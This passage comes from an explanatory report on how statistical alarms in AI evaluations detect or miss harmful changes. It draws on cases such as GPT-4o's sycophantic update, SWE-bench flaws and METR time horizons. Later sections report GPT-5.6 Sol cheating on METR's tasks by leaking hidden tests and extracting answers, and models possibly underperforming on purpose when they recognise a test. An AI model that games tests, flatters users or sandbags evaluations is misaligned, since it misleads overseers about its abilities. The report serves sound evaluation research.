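Zhang and colleagues found that the fragile questions barely overlapped between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a list of questions that were fragile in one model is little help in predicting which will be fragile in another. Within a single model, questions it had already answered with low confidence tended to change more, though not in a predictable direction, which fits what Dutta and colleagues found about narrow margins. This suggests building a must-pass list from questions that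 the old version always answered correctly and with a wide margin, because a failure on one of those is much less likely to be a random flip.

### What two developers' evaluations missed

Developers have also missed harmful changes for reasons that have little to do with averaging. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

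The new version of the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small share of users who got it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and now calls this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no sycophancy score in its release process, so averaging can't have hidden one. A change of tone probably affects a large share of conversations, so the average score on even a modest sycophancy test might have detected it. The A/B tests also used averages, but they measured what users enjoyed. If users enjoy flattery, making those tests larger and more precise would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

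The testers' remarks are the closest thing here to a single-event alarm. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on qualitative warnings, even when the A/B tests look good. That is reasonable, but one case is little evidence of how reliable such warnings are, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt that something was off about an update that turned out to be fine.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is more relevant to averages, because one of the faults began in a very small share of traffic. On 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The harm was also uneven, because a user whose request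 went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose the model normally got 80% of requests right, but 60% on the wrong servers. Misrouting 0.8% of traffic would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 points, and an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would need about 390,000 graded requests to detect the drop. Misrouting 16% of traffic would lower accuracy by 3.2 points, and the alarm would need about 970.

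Looking for the largest deviation among groups of requests would have required far fewer graded requests, if Anthropic had known how to group its traffic. Suppose it had divided the traffic by server into 125 equal groups, and all the misrouted requests were in one of them. Grading about 70 requests per group, or 8,800 in total, would have been enough to find that group at the same error rates, even after allowing for 125 comparisons. But if Anthropic had divided the traffic by country or subject instead, the misrouted requests would have been spread over all the groups, and the method would have lost its advantage.

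Another bug was well suited to an alarm that goes off after a single event. It occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code. A working model almost never inserts a Thai greeting into an English answer, so even one is good evidence of a fault. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

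The postmortem doesn't show that single events would generally have been enough. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only when they became more frequent and persistent. It blames its evaluations for being too noisy and for failing to capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Even a very sensitive metric can't detect a routing error if the test requests never pass through the faulty route. Anthropic also plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

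Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding assistant to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and found that the instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3%. An average did detect the harm once it covered the right tasks. Averaging across evaluations would have diluted it again, since a 3-point drop on one evaluation out of 20 lowers the overall mean by only 0.15 points. Watching all 20 separately avoids this, but if they are independent, each one would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% to keep the combined rate at 5%.

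## What one success, or none, shows about the true rate

One Thai greeting in an English answer is good evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show whether the fault affects one answer in a hundred or one in a million. Similarly, if the grading is correct, one success at a dangerous task proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, even if every later attempt fails, but the success rate remains almost unknown.

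The usual way to express this uncertainty is an exact 95% confidence interval, which leaves out rates so low or so high that the observed result would be very surprising:

| Result | Lowest rate in the interval | Highest rate in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1 success in 10 attempts | 0.25% | 45% |
| 1 success in 300 attempts | 0.008% | 1.8% |

In the second and third rows, the highest rate is more than 170 times the lowest. One success is enough to set off an alarm that should sound if the model can do the task at all. But with a range this wide, a developer whose alarm should sound if the rate exceeds 1% can't tell from one success whether it does, even if the success came within the first ten attempts.

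A single clean attempt is much weaker evidence than a single success. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) studied office tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract, that AI agents sometimes carry out in a damaging way. In the development data, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once in eight runs, but none did so more than three times. An audit that ran each combination once would have missed the damage 80% of the time. Even with eight runs, an agent that causes damage in one run out of eight on average will have no damaging runs about a third of the time, so there were probably other damaging combinations that the study didn't count.

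### The 3/n rule

Suppose a model has n independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

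p ≈ 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The any-success alarm with 30 attempts can stay silent even if the model succeeds almost one time in ten. Running ten times as many attempts lowers this limit tenfold, but no number of attempts lowers it to zero.

The 3 is for 95% confidence, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. According to *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), an evaluator at that level needs 90 attempts with no successes to rule out a rate of 5%, and 459 to rule out 1%. The paper also calculates that if the true rate is 1%, a test of 96 attempts finds at least one success 62% of the time.

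### Three completions in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

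| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

The first completion showed that a model could carry out the whole attack. How often each model succeeds is much less certain. The two Mythos checkpoints completed the attack nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of those nine completions 18% of the time, so these results alone are weak evidence that it is better.

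Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger, though. It finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint didn't finish it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, two equally good checkpoints would show a gap this large across both networks only about 3% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger, and the earlier one as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities.

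The average number of completed steps gave an earlier warning than full completion. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps while its completion rate was still zero. An alarm set at an average of 12 steps would have gone off for Opus 4.6, but one that required a completed attack would not have gone off until Mythos Preview. The threshold of 12 is arbitrary, though, and someone would have had to choose it before knowing which steps were hard.

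Much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps comes from its three completed attacks, even though its average of 22 steps seems to show the improvement more clearly than 3 completions against 0. Those three attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in its ten attempts, and the other seven attempts averaged only about 18. Without the completed attacks, the gap between the models would have been about two steps instead of six. With so few attempts, a few exceptional runs can change an average a lot.

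A zero may reveal little about why a model failed. In Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment), the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The successes are also limited evidence, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

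### What a negative result can establish

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on a model's capabilities. The 3/n rule is consistent with this because it only bounds the success rate of one model on one kind of task with one way of prompting it. An attacker with better tools or more patience may succeed more often. Even a claim about a family of similar tasks needs some justification if the evaluator has tested only a few of them. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski are working on a theory of when such a claim is possible.

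Once the conditions are fixed, the question is statistical, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat it as a one-sided test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* The evaluator chooses a threshold rate p₀ and asks whether k successes in n attempts are few enough to conclude that the true rate is lower. With a threshold of 1% and 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 299 attempts if none succeeds and 473 if one does.

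The test can also fail to clear a model whose true rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of having no successes in 299 attempts, and at 0.5% the chance falls to 22%. An evaluator who wants to clear such models reliably has to run more attempts and allow for some successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that a sequential test, like Wald's, can reach the same reliability with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The 299 attempts can't be reduced this way, because a model with a 1% success rate would have more than a 5% chance of having no successes in any shorter run.

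Testing several capabilities raises the required number of attempts again, because the chances of error add up. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose standard corrections, the simplest of which divides the 5% chance of error among the claims of absence. With ten capabilities, each would need 528 clean attempts instead of 299. Applying their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings had too few attempts to support the policy claims attached to them.

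Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is more optimistic about common harms. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, often with a fixed list of prompts. AdvBench, a well-known list, has 520. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p, and asks how far a result should shift the odds between them. Starting from even odds, the odds in favor of the higher rate become:

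| Rates compared | After no harmful answers in 520 | After one harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 to 1 | 0.15 to 1 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 to 1 | 1.54 to 1 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 to 1 | 1.95 to 1 |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers. Even a single harmful answer is evidence for the lower rate, so an alarm that sounded at the first one would be misleading. In the last row, a clean result is almost worthless as evidence, because a model with either rate would probably pass. One harmful answer nearly doubles the odds in favor of the higher rate, which is about the most one answer can do when one rate is twice the other.

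One failure can be much stronger evidence when the alternative is that the model can't produce the harmful output at all. If the testing procedure wrongly reports a reproduced harmful output 5% of the time, then under Kaur's formula one such report multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 20.

Kaur also points out that groups of similar prompts provide less evidence than their number suggests, as with DROP's grouped questions. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300 prompts carry roughly as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit on the true rate after a test with no successes is nearer 2% than 1%. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one attack campaign rather than a hundred independent tests.

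A campaign can still be much more informative than a list of prompts. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. An evaluator using a list of prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much. But the evaluator has to know both of the campaign's success rates, and measuring the rate against dangerous models means running the campaign on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

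Developers often omit even the basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials. A reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate unless the number of trials is also given. With zero harmful outputs in 5 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, and with zero in 30 it could be as high as 9.5%.

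Even exact counts can leave an important rate unclear. For Claude 2's model card, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do this. The share of harmful answers could be considerably lower, because a flagged prompt may have produced only one harmful answer out of five, and the card doesn't give the total number of harmful answers.

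### What rare failures cost to measure

Small rates matter because people use models so often. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses on average would probably not appear in a test of a few thousand prompts. Over 100,000 uses, though, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and over a million uses the expected number is ten. GPT-5.2 Thinking avoided violations in 99.9441% of cases on OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* points out that this rate would still mean more than 500 violations per million requests. Ordinary requests are probably less provocative than safety tests, so the real figure may be lower.

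Measuring such rates directly takes an enormous number of attempts. When p is small, the standard error of the mean is about √(p/n), so an error of ε requires

n ≈ p/ε².

Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)², or 10 million attempts. About 100 of these would be failures, and a count of 100 varies randomly by about 10, which gives a relative error of 10%. The relative error depends on the number of failures rather than the number of attempts, so reducing it to 1% would require 10,000 failures and a billion attempts.

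An alarm doesn't always need such precision. About 300,000 attempts without a failure are enough to conclude that the rate is below 10⁻⁵. To detect a doubling from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, a developer who knows the old rate could run a million attempts and sound the alarm at 16 or more failures. They would expect 10 failures at the old rate and 20 at the new one, so the false-alarm rate would be about 5% and the detection power 84%. But a million attempts are far too many for a task that takes an agent hours.

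### Sampling where failures are likely

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed, by finding the questions that cause most of the failures. The questions come from school mathematics templates with interchangeable names and numbers. On a template about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about making coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the recipe had a ratio with one cup of water, which the model tended to convert needlessly into teaspoons.

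The search, called the cross-entropy method, starts by choosing every value with equal probability. After each round, it makes the values that appeared in failed questions somewhat more likely. After ten rounds, the researchers mix in some of the original uniform sampling, so that they don't neglect the rest of the questions. They then estimate the failure rate as

(1/N) × Σ f(Z) × P(Z)/Q(Z),

where f(Z) is 1 if the model fails question Z and 0 otherwise. P(Z) is the probability of choosing the question under uniform sampling, and Q(Z) is its probability under the new sampling. Suppose a troublesome number appears in 10% of the original questions and 90% of the sampled ones. Each failure with that number counts as one ninth of a failure, while any other failure counts as nine. The estimate is therefore correct on average even though the sample is deliberately unrepresentative.

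The reduction in questions varies widely. On one template, the method needed 156 times fewer questions to estimate Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failure rate with an interval of the same width. On another, where the model failed 2.59% of the time and its failures were less concentrated, the method did not reduce the number of questions. Most estimates had a standard error of around 1% of the failure rate, though some reached 5%.

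The largest saving is also less useful for safety alarms than it sounds. The researchers asked each question several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong, which removes isolated mistakes and leaves consistent ones. For Gemini on the best template, the saving was 156-fold with 16 answers per question, less than threefold with 8, and almost nothing with 4. But a user normally sees a single answer, and a safety alarm may need to catch one isolated harmful answer. The researchers acknowledge that the method may work less well without majority voting.

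The search also uses failures to adjust its sampling, so a round without any leaves the sampling unchanged. For combinations of model and template with no failures in a million samples, the researchers could report only an upper limit on the failure rate, 0.00053% at 99% confidence. This limit comes from the same calculation as the 3/n rule, with a larger constant.

### Forecasting from prompts that haven't failed

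A prompt that produces no harmful answer in a test may still have a small chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance, which they call the elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to write the sentence. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest one in a much larger set.

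Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in large samples, suggests that for many distributions

−log(−log Q(n)) = a + b × log n,

a straight line if you plot the left side against log n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in their test and extend it. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by a third again for every further factor of ten. That gives about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

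They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of focusing on the highest.

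Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some were so far off that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The largest relative errors mattered little in this experiment because they concerned tiny probabilities. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

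The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each refusal. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, but a popular model may receive billions of requests a day.

They suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability while people use the model, and using it to forecast how long the model can run before the risk becomes too high. An alarm on this number would combine advantages of both kinds of metric, because the number can rise before any harmful answer appears, as a smooth average can, but thousands of harmless prompts can't dilute it. But the threshold would need a wide margin, because more than a quarter of the forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten. A forecast of 0.2% shouldn't reassure a developer who wants to keep the worst prompt below 1%.

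## How errors in the test affect each kind of metric

The calculations so far assume that the test works. In practice, graders make mistakes, a change in wording can shift the score, and a model may perform below its ability. The harm these errors do depends partly on the kind of metric.

### Wrong grades

Suppose a perfect model answers 200 questions, and the grader wrongly fails 0.5% of correct answers. An alarm that sounds at any failure will sound in about 63% of tests (1 − 0.995^200), while the model's average score will be about 99.5% instead of 100%. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% would require a grader that wrongly fails no more than one correct answer in about 3,900.

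The lost half point matters even less when a developer compares two versions with the same grader. Let p be the model's true failure rate, f the share of correct answers that the grader fails and m the share of wrong answers that it passes. The observed failure rate is

f + p(1 − f − m).

The f at the front is the same for both versions, so it cancels when one measured rate is subtracted from the other. If f is 0.5% and m is 10%, a rise in the true failure rate from 1% to 2% raises the measured rate by about 0.9 points instead of 1.

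Defenders of single-event alarms usually reply that somebody can read the failing answer. In this example, each test produces one false failure on average, and checking it might take a minute. If the answer key is wrong, the tester can correct it permanently. A developer who sees an average of 99.5% has no particular reason to look at individual answers. Reading answers also guards against larger errors. If a new version starts writing 10,414 with a comma and the grader accepts only 10414, accuracy will collapse, and the tester can see why by reading a single failed answer.

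But as models improve, a growing share of reported failures are the grader's mistakes. If f is 0.5% and the grader passes no wrong answers, 91% of reported failures are genuine when the true failure rate is 5%, half are genuine when it is 0.5%, and 9% when it is 0.05%. Reading the reported failures also can't reveal wrong answers that the grader passed.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Wrong grades can be common even in a test that experts have checked. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model must change the code without seeing the tests that grade its work, and it solves a problem only if every test passes. OpenAI chose the 500 in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each one.

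OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require specific implementation details and so reject many correct solutions. One requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. The remaining seven have other flaws.

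The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, but 82 problems are still 16.4% of the benchmark. An alarm that sounded at any failure would have sounded for practically every model. An alarm based on the average score would also have been unreliable, and if it was for dangerous capabilities, it could have failed to sound when it should. A model that always wrote correct code but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might have scored only 83.6%, so an alarm set at 90% would have missed it. Models were already close to 83.6%, as the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

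Other errors raised the average. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the developers had added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that it had seen the release notes in training. In the average, these solutions looked like progress. OpenAI became suspicious because particular problems should have been almost impossible to solve, which is good evidence for inspecting individual cases.

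OpenAI's audit does not show that inspection is easy. It involved six reviews for each of 138 problems, more than 800 in total, and the flaws had remained after three experts checked the problems in 2024. OpenAI also chose problems that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that reject good code but was unlikely to find tests that accept bad code. It recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken.

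### When an average is stable

Chance has little effect on averages. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) asked several open models the same questions with five different random seeds. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B varied by only 2.3 points, although just 38% of its answers were the same all five times. An alarm triggered by any changed answer would have been useless here, because changing the seed would have been enough to set it off.

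Changes in wording, by contrast, can push many answers the same way. Nalbandyan and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied the instructions across ten ordinary prompts. They summarize the effect on MMLU-Pro as up to 10%, but their detailed results range from 1.3% to 15.2% depending on the model, even after excluding one prompt that hurt every model. The exam has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error from sampling them is less than half a percentage point. Adding more questions would reduce that error but not the effect of the prompt.

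Keeping the prompt fixed helps, as it does with ZEH, which also depends on wording, but two models may react differently to the same format. When Nalbandyan and colleagues reordered the answer options so that the correct one always had the same letter, the gap between the largest Llama-3.1 model and the 70-billion-parameter one could be 1 point or 12, depending on the order. An accuracy alarm could go off with one order but not another. Averaging over several prompts and orders is safer than relying on one arbitrary choice.

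An average can also depend heavily on a few parts of the test. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared top models on ten public leaderboards and checked whether the leader's advantage was more than tiny relative to the variation between datasets, whether the leader won on more than 60% of the datasets, and whether it would still lead if up to a fifth of them were removed. The leader failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons. Using 57 exam subjects instead of 7 made no real difference. An average decided by two or three datasets has some of the fragility of a single-event metric.

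### How METR fits a time horizon

The best-known average with this problem is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

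P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, where the formula gives a 50% success rate, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of t. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

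The same curve would put the 99% horizon at 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. If 1% of short tasks were impossible because of a mistake, even a perfect model could only just reach 99%. Such mistakes affect a 50% horizon much less, provided there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon.

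The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs per task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on a task it always solves adds almost no information.

### Near the ceiling

In January 2026, METR warned that time horizons are not precise. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, compared with less than 5 times for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (75 to 350 minutes). METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping, or refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data. If only a few long tasks limit the estimated horizon, some resamples will leave out the ones the model failed, and the estimate will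 rise sharply.

METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are at least 16 hours long, and METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If those five tasks alone determined the horizon and β were 1, solving three of them instead of two would multiply the horizon by 2.25. The actual fit uses all the tasks, so the effect would be smaller, but it could easily determine whether an alarm sounds. *How to game the METR plot* criticized an earlier suite for a similar reason: only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably.

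Adding tasks, the obvious remedy, also changes the results. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes, so the increase would have triggered an alarm set at three hours even though the model had not changed.

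The human times contain errors as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change their growth rate. The doubling time could change more if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this.

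This suggests setting an alarm on unusually fast growth instead of a particular number of hours. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in the 3-to-30-minute range could set off an alarm without an equally large gain in ability.

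### Three horizons for one model

Sometimes the testers can find the suspicious runs and still not know how to score them. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

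| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An alarm set at 16 hours would not sound under the standard method but would under the other two. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

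Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard result would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. But when a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Reading the transcript proves only that this success doesn't count. An alarm triggered by a single completion of a 16-hour task would have the same problem. METR called none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models.

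METR has since moved towards harder tasks. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks over ten business days. METR published its latest results on 20 November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Tasks like this raise the test's ceiling, but they replace an automatic check with human judgment, which introduces its own grading errors.

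### When the model doesn't show what it can do

A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation, and it can require better prompts, suitable tools, more time or the removal of safety filters. METR tries different agent software on a small set of practice tasks before it runs the main test, and afterwards checks that the test's limits did not hold the model back.

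Suppose a model would succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time with good tools, but only 0.1% of the time in a badly prepared test. With 30 attempts, an alarm set to go off at any success would do so 3% of the time instead of 96%. Running 3,000 attempts would raise this to 95%, so extra attempts can make up for the bad preparation as long as the model still succeeds occasionally. But they make an alarm that requires a mean of 1.5% less likely to go off, because the mean gets closer to 0.1%. If something in the test blocks every success, neither alarm will go off, however many attempts are run.

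Safety filters can lower a model's test scores. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, a test of long professional tasks by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis says that filters lowered both scores, and that Astra moves up to first place if you leave out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributes to looser filters. The filtered scores are fine for somebody choosing a product but are a poor guide to what a thief could do with the model's weights, so testers of dangerous capabilities need access to a version without filters. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably served this purpose.

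A model might also hold back deliberately. In a February 2026 progress report, METR wrote that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and that it had improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Repeated attempts help little, because a model that recognizes the test once will probably recognize it again. It also matters little whether the developer counts successes or averages them.

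It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a model has underperformed on purpose. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. It also did slightly worse on one group of biology tests. Mowshowitz worries that it may have done so deliberately, though he admits that this reflects his general concern more than these scores. A small drop is weak evidence, since chance or stricter refusals could also cause one.

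A developer can at least treat a surprisingly low score as an alarm too. If a new model is better than its predecessor at most things but worse at a dangerous task, the developer should look for the reason and retest the model with better elicitation before accepting the score. This check won't catch a model that holds back just enough to match its predecessor.

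## Which mistake costs more, and what developers have chosen

Retesting a model because of a suspiciously low score takes time and money, and often nothing will be wrong. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with missing a real problem.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given the test result and everything else the developer knows. C_false is the cost of acting when the model is safe, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying a release. C_miss is the extra harm that results from doing nothing when the model is dangerous. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper if

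p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

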